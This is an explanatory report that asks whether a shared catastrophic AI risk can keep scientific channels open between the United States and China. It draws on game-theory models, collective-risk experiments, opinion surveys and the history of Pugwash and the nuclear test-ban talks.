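# Can a shared catastrophic risk keep scientific channels open between rival AI powers?

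## The question, the terms and how each case is judged

Scientists in rival states have often kept exchanging technical knowledge while their governments were at odds. A scientific channel is a repeated exchange of this kind between experts, whether official or not. In artificial intelligence (AI), the most important rivals are the United States and China, which lead the field and treat each other as competitors. Some scientists and officials believe that channels between the two countries can stay open if both regard advanced AI as a danger to all of humanity. This belief has mattered in practice since September 2026, when the two governments agreed on a line for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

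The evidence on whether a shared danger keeps scientific channels open between rivals comes from ten cases. One is a set of laboratory experiments on shared danger. Six are histories: the science behind the nuclear test ban, a research institute that East and West ran together, the study of nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause), exchanges between nuclear weapons laboratories, epidemics, and, as a single case, the ozone layer and the climate. The other three are the kinds of AI channel that exist between China and the West in 2026: unofficial dialogues, international scientific bodies and government talks.

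### The claim in its strongest form

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks helped found modern AI, has made the claim about as strongly as anyone. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, he said that people cooperate when their interests align, and that every country wants to stop AI from taking over. If one country found a good way to do that, he told Yicai Global (*'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*), "they would be very happy to share it with other countries".

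Loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system, would harm both the country whose laboratory caused it and that country's rival. A country that shares a method for preventing it therefore protects itself, even if the recipient is an enemy. Ordinary political disputes, such as a trade war or a spy scandal, don't change this, so rivals have a reason to keep sharing this part of science even when relations are at their worst.

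Any of the steps can fail. Both sides first have to believe in the danger, and leaders have disagreed about larger and more visible ones. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, which summarises a paper in the European Journal of International Relations, reports that leading scientists called for international control when the atomic bomb was new, but President Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it.

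The knowledge also has to be useful for prevention and little else, which is hard to arrange in AI. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This makes the model easier to steer, which reduces accidents, but also more useful to its owner. A country that teaches a rival the technique improves the rival's products and perhaps its weapons. This is leakage, meaning useful knowledge that reaches the rival as a side effect of cooperation. The country that happily shares knowledge in Hinton's argument loses nothing by it, but a real one might.

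The claim under test concerns dangers that people present as shared, and a danger can also be shared without being presented that way. Loss of control over AI could threaten everyone while every government talked only about winning, and the shared danger would then not help scientists who wanted to meet.

### One attack, two descriptions

Shared-risk framing presents a danger as a threat to all of humanity, which rivals have a common interest in preventing. Security framing presents the same technology or danger as a matter of national advantage and protection against the rival.

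Suppose a criminal group with no government backing gets hold of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, and uses it to break into the software that runs hospitals and power grids. An official who favours shared-risk framing will point out that the group could attack Shanghai as easily as Chicago. R. David Edelman, who has taken part in a long-running unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts, describes such misuse this way in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He says that hacking and biological attacks by non-state groups are global issues that worry both countries. Practical cooperation could easily follow, with experts on the two sides comparing how they test models for hacking ability and each side warning the other when an attack begins.

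An official who favours security framing sees the same break-in as a sign of how exposed the country is while a rival is watching. Guest and Williams set out what the rival could learn from a frank conversation. If other countries know that one country's AI-based cyber defence is superior, they may spend more on attack. If a country admits that the AI systems in its critical infrastructure are fragile, it tells its rivals where to strike. This official would therefore classify the details and tighten control over the model, and would see the warning as a leak, although the other official considers it a duty.

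Hinton thinks cooperation is possible on preventing an AI takeover but unlikely on offensive uses of AI, including cyberattacks, according to *'Godfather of AI' warns governments to collaborate before it's too late*, a report preserved by News Sniffer. The criminal group falls between these cases because both governments fear it, but both presumably want to keep the skill it used for themselves.

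Security framing is the more familiar of the two in Washington. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a narrative in which the superpowers are already racing, and cite a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches people at most mental tasks. They combine the two framings in their own case against racing, warning that the United States might lose, the race might start a war, and everyone might lose control of the result. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found national-security language throughout large AI companies' submissions to the US government on its AI Action Plan. It argues that regulation becomes very hard to defend once leadership in AI is treated as a matter of national survival.

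### Tracks one, 1.5 and two

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track one means talks between governments. Only participants in these talks can commit a state, by signing an agreement or releasing secret data. But they speak under instructions, and a government can stop the talks to show displeasure. Sometimes governments cannot start them. Peter Jones, a scholar of unofficial diplomacy, recalls in Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015) that influential Israelis and Palestinians first met unofficially, when Israeli law forbade citizens to meet anyone from the Palestine Liberation Organization.

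Track two means talks between private experts only, many of them academics or retired officials. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term in the early 1980s, though the practice is older. Participants can test ideas that no official could voice, but they cannot negotiate. Governments can disown whatever comes of the talks, which Edelman counts among the main merits of the format. George Shultz, US secretary of state in the 1980s, wrote in a foreword to a book by Jones that he had more than once had his staff tell a foreign government that Washington had nothing to do with some private initiative.

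Track two can pass ideas, and sometimes people, into official talks. Jones's best example is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Some official negotiators on both sides had met earlier in unofficial dialogues. He thinks the dialogues probably did not cause the agreement but is sure they prepared the ground for it.

Track 1.5 dialogues include private experts as well as officials who attend in a private or half-official capacity. Ideas reach ministries more directly than in track two, but the officials also bring official caution to the discussion. Jones calls the underlying trade-off between access and independence the "Autonomy Dilemma". Well-connected participants can get a hearing for their conclusions, but they tend to think alike and drift back towards official positions. Independent participants think more freely, but officials neither know nor trust them.

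It is uncertain how well this kind of dialogue works. *Track 2 Dialogues*, a 2023 review by Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar for the United States Institute of Peace, describes some of the evidence as dubious and finds none on certain points. It also covers conflicts between identity groups, where the aim is often to build trust or draft a peace proposal. A scientific channel can produce warm relations and a joint statement without any exchange of science, so this report judges channels by their technical content.

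### Experts who agree, and officials who sound the alarm

The theory behind the hopeful side of the claim concerns "epistemic communities". The term was already in use, mostly for groups of scientists, when Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge relevant to policy. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem and which policies would affect it, and standards for judging whether a finding is valid. They also share a policy project, which they pursue because they think it will improve human welfare.

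Such a network gains influence when governments are uncertain. In one of Haas's examples, leaders facing a threat to the ozone layer could not work out their national interest from political rules of thumb, because they did not know what effects the chemistry would have. They turned to specialists, whose account of cause and effect then shaped what the leaders took the national interest to be. If specialists in several countries shared one account, those countries' interests converged. If the specialists' views also became established in ministries and international secretariats, cooperation could outlast the balance of power that first allowed it.

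Haas accepts that how far states follow the experts still depends heavily on power. One study in the collection he introduces, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only in areas away from the "political whirl". AI is not such an area, and it may also lack the shared account of causes. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that even survival fails to unite humanity because countries now compete over how to define AI risk. Nuclear weapons have a measurable blast and climate change has measurable indicators, but nobody can settle whether the greatest risk from AI is unemployment, discrimination, a machine takeover or something not yet named.

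The other theory, securitization, gives more reason for worry. The political scientists Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver developed it to explain how an issue leaves ordinary politics and becomes a matter of survival. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver treats "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as a promise does. When a state's representative calls something a security problem, the state claims a special right to use whatever means it needs to block the threat. Leaders can exploit this to take control of an issue because, in Wæver's words, "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so".

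*High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies the theory to AI, counts a move as successful only if its audience accepts it, whether that is the public, legislators or another relevant group. It lists cases where this has happened in the United States: export controls on semiconductors, restrictions on Chinese investment in American AI, and limits on visas for Chinese AI researchers. Of these, the visa limits threaten scientific channels most directly, since a channel can survive restrictions on chips and investment.

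A scientist who warns that AI could destroy humanity therefore takes a risk. The warning may bring rivals together, or it may persuade each government that AI is too important to leave to scientists who talk to foreigners. Wæver gives a reason to expect the second outcome. In his view, the concept of security belongs to the state, and a speaker has no established practice of security for humanity to appeal to instead.

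Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, studied this contest in his dissertation. Its abstract, on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, contrasts "humanity securitization" with "national securitization", much the same pair as shared-risk and security framing. Sears examined the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention and AI since 2014. He concluded that the great powers decide the outcome, and that national securitization wins when the distribution of power is unstable, when domestic groups push for it, or when leaders fear the rival more than the shared danger.

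If Sears is right, the claim under test partly reverses cause and effect. Rivalry would determine how the risk is framed, and the shared-risk framing would fade just when scientists needed its protection. Haas's account allows that habits and institutions experts built while relations were good may keep a channel open when relations worsen. The two accounts therefore imply different outcomes in a crisis.

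### Five questions, and four other reasons a channel might last

The same five questions apply to every case.

1. How did people frame the danger? It matters who called it a threat to everyone, and whether the other side ever described it in the same way.
2. What did the experts exchange? General findings are cheap to share. Ding, whose study of nuclear safety cooperation Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, summarises, found that complex safety technology requires close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.
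3. What crisis came? A channel that has met only fair weather is no evidence either way.
4. Did the channel survive? It counts as durable if it kept exchanging technical content through a serious political crisis or a change of government. Annual dinners do not qualify.
5. Who used the framing for advantage? Instrumental use means invoking the shared danger to gain an edge over the rival or to serve an unrelated goal.

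Suspicion that a state is using cooperation for its own advantage can do as much damage as the state actually doing so. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have handed dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues, as reported by Hatz, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Appeals to openness raise the same suspicion in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Xi Jinping called on countries to oppose "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI. He was arguing for cooperation, but he was also repeating a long-standing complaint from China, which US export controls are meant to hold back.

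Even where a channel survived, the shared danger may have had little to do with it. Each side may have depended on something only the other could supply, such as data or access to a site, in which case the channel should end once one side can manage alone. A leader may have wanted it, and then it should be at risk when that leader leaves. It may have had independent money, for instance from a foundation, that no legislature could cut. Jones notes that track two needs some money, though not much, and that Canada used to pay for such dialogues but stopped. Or the stakes may have been too low for anyone with power to care about closing it, as the finding about the "political whirl" would suggest.

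These explanations overlap, and studying a single case is rarely enough to separate them. The strongest evidence for the claim would be a channel that kept carrying sensitive knowledge during a crisis, even though leaders disliked it and could have cut its funding. A long-lived seminar on a harmless subject is almost no evidence for the claim.

The ten cases are a small sample and were not chosen at random. All of them left records, while channels that closed early, or that two suspicious governments never allowed to open, mostly left none. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) study attempts to have nuclear weapons and climate change treated as threats to all of humanity, and they complain that scholars generally neglect the attempts that failed. The nuclear histories are also weaker evidence about AI, because private companies develop most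 advanced AI and, as critics cited by Hatz point out, its development is hard to detect from outside.

Survival and influence are also separate measures. Experts can meet for thirty years without changing a decision, while an idea from a channel that closed after two years can later appear in a treaty. The Iran dialogues would rate poorly as institutions but rather well as preparation. Where the record allows, it is worth asking what a channel changed as well as how long it lasted, although influence is much harder to establish because officials seldom say where they got an idea.

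## When a common danger makes rivals cooperate: theory and experiments

Hinton's argument works if a country loses nothing by sharing a method for keeping AI under control. If it does lose something, a common danger may not be enough to make rivals share, and a small model shows when it is.

Suppose two rival countries each have a safety finding that the other lacks. Each decides whether to share its finding without knowing what the other will do. A shared finding makes a catastrophe slightly less likely, and because the catastrophe would strike both countries, both benefit equally, whichever one shared it. The benefit to each country, B, is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the loss. If the loss is 100 units for each country and the finding lowers the probability by one percentage point, B = 0.01 × 100 = 1.

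The country that shares also loses K through leakage. K covers whatever the rival learns that helps its products or weapons, and the trouble officials may face at home for having helped a rival. The table shows what one country gains or loses in each situation.

| What happens | Payoff | K = 0.6 | K = 1.5 | K = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries share | 2B − K | 1.4 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| It shares and the rival withholds | B − K | 0.4 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
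| It withholds and the rival shares | B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither shares | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At K = 0.6, a country does better by sharing whatever its rival does. Sharing raises its payoff from 1 to 1.4 if the rival shares and from 0 to 0.4 if the rival doesn't. At K = 1.5, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Sharing always lowers a country's own payoff by 0.5, so both withhold and get 0, although each would get 0.5 if both shared. At K = 2.5, even an honest exchange leaves both countries worse off than no exchange.

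The model treats leakage as a pure loss. If each country gained as much from the other's leaks as it lost through its own, an exchange would be worthwhile even at K = 2.5. Each would still be tempted to take without giving, however, and rivals rarely believe that the leaks are equal.

### How framing changes the sums

Shared-risk framing raises B, or at least leaders' estimate of it. If scientists persuade leaders that loss of control would be twice as bad as they thought, or that a joint method would cut its probability by two percentage points instead of one, B rises to 2. With K at 1.5, each country would then share even if it expected nothing in return.

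Fear of catastrophe is not enough to keep a channel open, however. B depends on how much the shared finding helps, so a minister who thinks catastrophe almost certain whatever scientists do will put B close to zero, just as a complacent minister would.

Security framing raises K, because giving away a finding seems like a greater loss once leaders describe the technology as the source of national strength. According to a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, information-sharing "becomes politically sensitive" under the "race" narrative, and cooperation on risk becomes a lower priority. If K rises from 0.6 to 1.5 while B stays at 1, both countries stop sharing even though they still believe in the danger.

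A single warning can raise both B and K, as one would expect from securitization theory. If it doubles B to 2 but raises K from 0.6 to 2.4, the scientists who gave the warning have closed their own channel. They can keep K down by choosing their subjects carefully, which is why *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) compares topics by risk.

### Why an uncertain future ends an exchange

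Repetition can sustain sharing in the middle case. Suppose each country shares for as long as the other does, and ends the exchange for good if the other withholds. At K = 1.5, a country that cheats gets 1 now and nothing afterwards, while a country that keeps sharing gets 0.5 every time. Which is better depends on the discount factor, δ, the weight a country gives the next exchange compared with the present one. It ranges from 0, when the future counts for nothing, to 1, when both exchanges count equally.

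Honest sharing is worth 0.5 + 0.5δ + 0.5δ² + … = 0.5 / (1 − δ). This is at least 1, the reward for cheating, when δ is at least 0.5. For other values of K between B and 2B, the exchange can hold if δ is at least K/B − 1. With B = 1, an exchange with K = 1.1 needs a δ of only 0.1, but one with K = 1.8 needs 0.8.

The discount factor δ combines patience with the chance that there will be a next exchange. Suppose a country's patience alone would give a δ of 0.9. If it is 95 percent sure that the next meeting will happen, its effective δ is about 0.86 and it shares. If a spy scandal then cuts that chance to 50 percent, its effective δ falls to 0.45 and it withholds, although it fears the catastrophe as much as before and nobody has forbidden the meeting. If the scandal also raises K to 1.8, even an 85 percent chance of meeting again is too low for the country to share.

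The threat to end the exchange for good is also hard to believe, since governments often resume talks they have broken off. A side that cheats gains an extra 0.5 once and loses 0.5 for each exchange it later misses. Suspending one exchange therefore deters nobody who discounts the future at all, and suspending two works only if δ is about 0.62 or more. Any punishment also depends on noticing the offence. A delegation can present its second-best result and withhold its best, and its hosts may never find out.

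In the historical cases, it mattered how much useful knowledge an exchange gave away and whether each side expected to return the following year.

### Games in which a whole group can lose

*The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (Milinski et al., 2008) tested the effect of a common danger with real money. The researchers gave students €40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, each student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group collected €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, everyone risked losing all their remaining money. The students knew the probability of that loss in advance. It was 90 percent for ten of the groups, 50 percent for another ten and 10 percent for the last ten.

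A student who contributed the fair share of €20 kept the other €20 for certain if the group reached the target. If nobody contributed, a student would keep an average of €4 at the 90 percent risk, €20 at 50 percent and €36 at 10 percent, so contributing was clearly worthwhile for a group only at the highest risk. Five of the ten groups reached the target at the 90 percent risk, and the other five came close. One group succeeded at 50 percent and none at 10 percent.

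People cooperated more when they faced a greater danger, which supports part of the claim. But half the groups still failed when disaster was 90 percent likely, and no government behaves as if loss of control over AI were that likely.

In that game, everyone knew that €120 was enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when nobody knows how much is enough. They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, for 40 games of ten players. Each student could buy ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player. In the simplest version, the group needed 150 chips to prevent a loss of €15 per player. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

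The economists then varied what was uncertain. In some games the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and in others the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200. In a fourth version both were uncertain. A spinning wheel determined the unknown values after the students had paid.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. Groups avoided catastrophe in 8 of 10 games when everything was known and in all 10 when only the loss was uncertain. Each of the two failures came from one player who gave far less than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, groups collected fewer than 80 chips on average, about half of what groups with a known threshold collected, and catastrophe struck in all 20 games.

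The reason is how much one more chip is worth to the player who buys it. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the group is on course to reach it exactly, a player who holds back a €1 chip will lose €15. If the threshold is somewhere between 100 and 200, an extra chip within that range lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the ordinary €0.05, so the buyer gains €0.20 for a chip that costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group of ten, so everyone would like the others to buy it, as in the middle column of the table.

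Players were also less likely to keep their pledges when the threshold was uncertain. When they knew the threshold, 98 percent gave at least what they had pledged. When they didn't, groups proposed higher targets, but around four in five players gave less than they had pledged. Players told the economists that they saw their proposals as a way to motivate the others. Countries may likewise promise more in joint statements at large international summits than they go on to deliver.

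Barrett and Dannenberg later tested a more precise prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, that cooperation succeeds while uncertainty about the threshold is small and fails once it passes a dividing line. Their players' behaviour changed sharply around that line, as predicted. With the stakes of the 2012 game, the line falls where the range of possible thresholds is about 16 chips wide, because a wider range makes one more chip worth less than €1 to its buyer.

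AI seems to be far on the wrong side of such a line, because experts don't know how capable a system must be before people lose control of it, or how much safety work would be enough. If the games are any guide, research into where the danger begins will achieve more than stronger warnings about how bad the outcome would be. Even a vague threshold may help, since other games of this kind suggest that players give more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none.

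The games leave out leakage, the main obstacle between rivals. A student who buys a chip pays for it, but the chip doesn't make any other player dangerous. The students were also equals with no shared past, and they saw exactly what everyone had paid, whereas a state often can't tell what its rival has held back.

They also decided for themselves, while negotiators answer to others. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, addressed this by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three. In the version published in Nature Communications in 2016, representatives played for their groups, which could vote them out between games. Voters tended to elect selfish players, who kept giving little while fairer players made up most of the shortfall. The groups still largely escaped disaster, but the selfish representatives and their voters gained the most. A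 common danger can therefore lead rivals to cooperate while rewarding those who contribute less.

### Robbers Cave

The best-known experiment on rivals with a common goal took place in the summer of 1954, when the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys of about eleven to a camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. The boys didn't know one another and didn't know they were in an experiment. The staff split them into two groups, which named themselves the Eagles and the Rattlers, and kept the groups apart for about a week before bringing them together for a tournament with prizes. The groups were soon trading insults, burning each other's flags and raiding each other's cabins.

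The researchers first tried plain contact, such as shared meals and films, but the boys threw food at each other during the meals. The researchers then set problems that neither group could solve alone. The staff blocked the camp's water supply, and both groups searched for the fault. The groups pooled their money to rent a film. When a truck meant to fetch food wouldn't start, both groups pulled it with their tug-of-war rope.

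After the first such problems, the boys went back to name-calling as soon as the job was done. After several, the hostility faded, and most of the boys wanted to ride home on the same bus. When the researchers asked the boys again to name their friends, the share they chose from the other group had risen from 6.4 to 36.4 percent among the Rattlers and from 7.5 to 23.2 percent among the Eagles.

Sherif's results suggest that contact alone does little and that rivals need to work on common tasks repeatedly. This matters for scientific channels, many of which consist of conferences and dinners. His tasks also involved no leakage, because the Eagles lost nothing when the Rattlers drank. In the model's terms, K was near zero, so rivals should cooperate without much persuasion.

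Later critics doubted that the boys had behaved naturally. The British psychologist Michael Billig argued in 1976 that the camp contained a third group, the researchers, who held all the power and set the other two against each other. *The Lost Boys* (2018), by the Australian writer Gina Perry, draws on Sherif's papers and interviews with former campers to describe an earlier attempt at a camp in upstate New York in 1953. The boys there had made friends before the staff divided them. They refused to turn on each other when provoked and began to suspect the adults, and Sherif ended the study. The success in Oklahoma was therefore a second try with a revised design, and it had no comparison group.

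Billig's point makes the study weaker evidence about boys but more interesting evidence about states. The adults could create an emergency whenever they needed one and make sure it was real for both groups, but no authority can do that for the United States and China. When one country announces a common emergency, the other has to consider whether someone created it deliberately.

### Can wording change support for cooperation with China?

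A survey experiment gives randomly chosen groups different texts and asks them all the same questions, so any difference in their answers comes from the texts. GovAI's 2019 paper *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* used this method to test framings of competition and shared danger. All the American respondents read that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read a short news article in which a security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead. Others read Elon Musk's warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. A third group read the same warning with an appeal by the physicist Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of everyone.

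The researchers asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI even if that risked intensifying the arms race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if it gave up some advantages. Most messages changed opinions little, but Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent. Hawking's appeal to common humanity, which was the most purely about shared risk of the three, had no such effect. Opinions on the two policies were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, so many respondents saw no conflict between racing China and working with it.

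One short article is a weak treatment, and the respondents answered before chatbots had made AI familiar. Newer work mostly measures opinion without assigning people a framing. It shows that belief in the danger is now common in the United States. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports a Politico poll in which 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same people were split over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind.

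Other polls also show people seeing both a large B and a large K. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an advocacy group's survey of 1,007 likely voters, 84 percent agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should address it. Yet 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats also supported export controls on AI to adversaries. Fifty-five percent supported coordinating standards, but that question was about allies.

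In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of 2,000 Americans rated their concern about a Chinese lead in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and people who knew more about AI were no more or less worried. RAND concludes that the worry is about China in general. If so, explaining the dangers of AI better may do little to make Americans less wary of sharing with China.

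Survey answers depend on how the question is worded. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that a majority would accept stricter rules even if it meant losing the lead, while Pew Research Center (2026) found that only 22 percent called American leadership not too important or not at all important. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent depending on the wording. None of these questions tested support for exchanging knowledge with a rival, which is different from support for domestic rules.

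Fear of AI may not lead people to favour international solutions. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents in several countries chose between packages of rules whose features the researchers varied. People who saw AI as riskier preferred safety over innovation more strongly. The researchers link a preference for international rules to another attitude, a willingness to solve global problems together even at some cost to sovereignty. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and American respondents had no clear preference.

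Talk of extinction may not motivate people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, and those about harm to jobs and children did best.

There is better evidence that one country's security measures change opinion in the other. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) used survey experiments in China to show that American protectionism lowered support for trade, and parallel experiments on technology cooperation gave the same result. This was partly because respondents wanted to retaliate against the United States in particular. Their retaliation resembles the punishment that sustains cooperation in the repeated-exchange model, except that people punish the whole country for a tariff, and scientists who had nothing to do with it may lose their partners.

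Survey respondents face no consequences for their answers, and the public rarely decides whether physicists or AI researchers may meet. Officials make that decision, often with secret information and under instructions from above. An official's personal risks and benefits can differ from the country's. Officials may be named in an inquiry if sensitive knowledge leaks, but they get no credit for preventing a catastrophe.

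## Pugwash and the scientists' talks on a nuclear test ban

In the 1950s, any official in Washington or Moscow who let nuclear physicists meet their rivals took that kind of personal risk. Even so, from 1957 Soviet and Western scientists met almost every year at an informal series of conferences named after the Canadian village of Pugwash. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Admirers of the conferences count the treaty as one of Pugwash's great successes, and the organisers of unofficial AI dialogues between Chinese and Western experts cite Pugwash as a model.

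### A manifesto without a Soviet signature

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on islanders and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote a warning, now known as the Russell-Einstein manifesto, which Albert Einstein signed days before he died. Russell read it to the press in London on 9 July 1955. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, count nine Nobel laureates among its eleven signatories. The manifesto is a clear example of shared-risk framing. It describes a "universal peril", calls on scientists to meet in conference, and asks its readers to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest".

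No Soviet scientist signed. Russell had written to the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who sent a cautiously favourable reply that the party leadership had approved. Skobeltsyn wanted to edit the text in person first, but never did. The only signatory from the Eastern bloc was Leopold Infeld, a Pole.

The manifesto's call for a conference was met in July 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries gathered in Pugwash. Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist from the village, paid for it. Participants attended as individuals and spoke off the record, and the organisers hoped they would carry ideas home to their governments. Unofficial talks of this kind were later called track two diplomacy. Nine of the first eleven conferences dealt with some aspect of a test ban.

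### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Governments would not sign a ban if they thought the other side could cheat unnoticed. Other countries can detect a test in the open air because its debris drifts across borders and aircraft can collect it. A deep underground test leaves its debris in the rock, and only a faint shaking of the ground reaches other countries, much like the shaking from a small earthquake.

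Explosions and earthquakes differ in how they start. An explosion pushes the rock outwards on every side, so the first movement at every seismic station is a push. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which pushes the ground in some directions and pulls it in others. A station that clearly records a pull first has therefore recorded an earthquake. But the first movement is the faintest part of the signal, and noise from wind, sea and traffic easily hides it. And if no station records a pull, the event may still be an earthquake, because the stations may all lie in directions where it pushed the ground first.

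In the spring of 1958 President Eisenhower and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to have experts study whether the world could police a test ban. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August, with delegations from four Western and four communist countries. It was an official, or track-one, meeting, although most of the delegates were scientists. The Americans wanted about 650 control posts and the Soviet side offered 100 to 110. The British brokered a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships, with posts 1,000 kilometres apart in earthquake regions and 1,700 elsewhere.

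The experts expected this system to detect explosions in the lower atmosphere down to about one kiloton (the Hiroshima bomb was about 15). They thought it could identify about 90 percent of continental earthquakes as natural when the quakes were as strong as a five-kiloton underground explosion. That would leave between 20 and 100 such events a year that might be bombs, and inspectors would have to visit some of the sites. The experts didn't settle how many visits there should be or who would make them.

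Gottstein and Matz (2007), in *Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice*, recommend that scientists lay out the options with their costs and risks and leave the choice to politicians. The experts in Geneva came fairly close to doing this. They agreed on what a given number of posts could detect, but measurements could not determine how much undetected cheating a country should accept. Formal negotiations opened on 31 October 1958, and by early November all three nuclear powers had stopped testing.

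### New data and a hole in the ground

The estimates for underground tests rested on a single explosion, a 1.7-kiloton test in Nevada in 1957 called Rainier. The United States fired several more underground shots in October 1958, just before the testing pause. They produced weaker signals at distant stations than the experts had assumed, so a signal of a given strength meant a bigger bomb. Because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, the number of earthquakes that could be mistaken for a bomb of a given size roughly doubled. The first ground movement also proved harder to read.

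The American delegation presented these findings in January 1959. The findings were real, but Soviet negotiators thought the United States was trying to get out of a technical agreement it had accepted in August. They refused at first to reopen the experts' report.

A second difficulty, which came from theory, was that a country might hide an underground test in a cavity. An ordinary underground explosion crushes the rock around it and pushes strongly on the rock beyond. In the middle of a large enough cavity, the same bomb puts too little pressure on the walls to break them, so they spring back and much less energy leaves as seismic waves. In 1959, Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, and his colleagues calculated that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of about 300, so that a 300-kiloton bomb would look like one kiloton. When the United States tried this with a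 small nuclear device in a Mississippi salt cavity in 1966, the signal was weaker by a factor of about 70.

Hiding a test in an underground cavity is much easier with small bombs. In deep salt, a one-kiloton explosion needs a cavity with a radius of roughly 25 metres, and the radius grows with the cube root of the yield. A five-kiloton explosion needs a radius of about 43 metres, which means digging out some 330,000 cubic metres of salt. A 300-kiloton explosion needs a radius of about 167 metres and a volume of nearly 20 million cubic metres, and it is hard to imagine anyone removing that much salt in secret.

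A second group of experts met in Geneva at the end of 1959 to discuss these issues, and the meeting ended in insults. The Soviet side said the American arguments were "on the brink of absurdity", and Eisenhower complained of "politically guided Soviet experts".

In *Scientific Culture and Its Role in International Negotiations*, Gottstein draws on his years as science attaché at the West German embassy in Washington to argue that scientists make good bridge-builders because they respect proof and change their minds when shown to be wrong. The 1959 delegates had the same training, and some of them had reached agreement a year earlier. But by 1959 each new finding had an obvious political use, and each side judged the other's physics by whom it helped.

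### Sealed boxes and the number of inspections

Inspection was the hardest part. To check a suspicious tremor, a foreign team would have to travel to the site and look for drill holes or traces of radioactive gas. The Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than it wanted the world to believe, and the visitors might discover this. In the sharing model, K, the harm from leakage, was high for Moscow and much lower for Washington, which had less to hide.

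At the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists jointly proposed a less intrusive way to monitor a test ban. An international body would put seismometers in sealed boxes that nobody could open without leaving a trace. The host country would install the boxes and return them periodically so that others could read the records. These "black boxes" would supply data from deep inside the Soviet Union without requiring foreigners to live there. They would also reduce the number of unexplained tremors, and therefore the need for inspections. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy offering three automatic stations and two or three inspections a year.

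Washington wanted more boxes and eight to ten inspections, and later came down to seven inspections. The number affected the chance of detecting a secret test. Suppose 50 tremors a year on Soviet territory remain unexplained, five of them are secret tests, and the inspectors choose at random. Seven inspections would give them about a 55 percent chance of visiting at least one test site, and three would give them about 28 percent. Intelligence from other sources would improve both figures. A 28 percent chance might be enough to deter a government that feared exposure, but even 55 percent might not satisfy the US Senate, which had to approve any treaty by a two-thirds majority.

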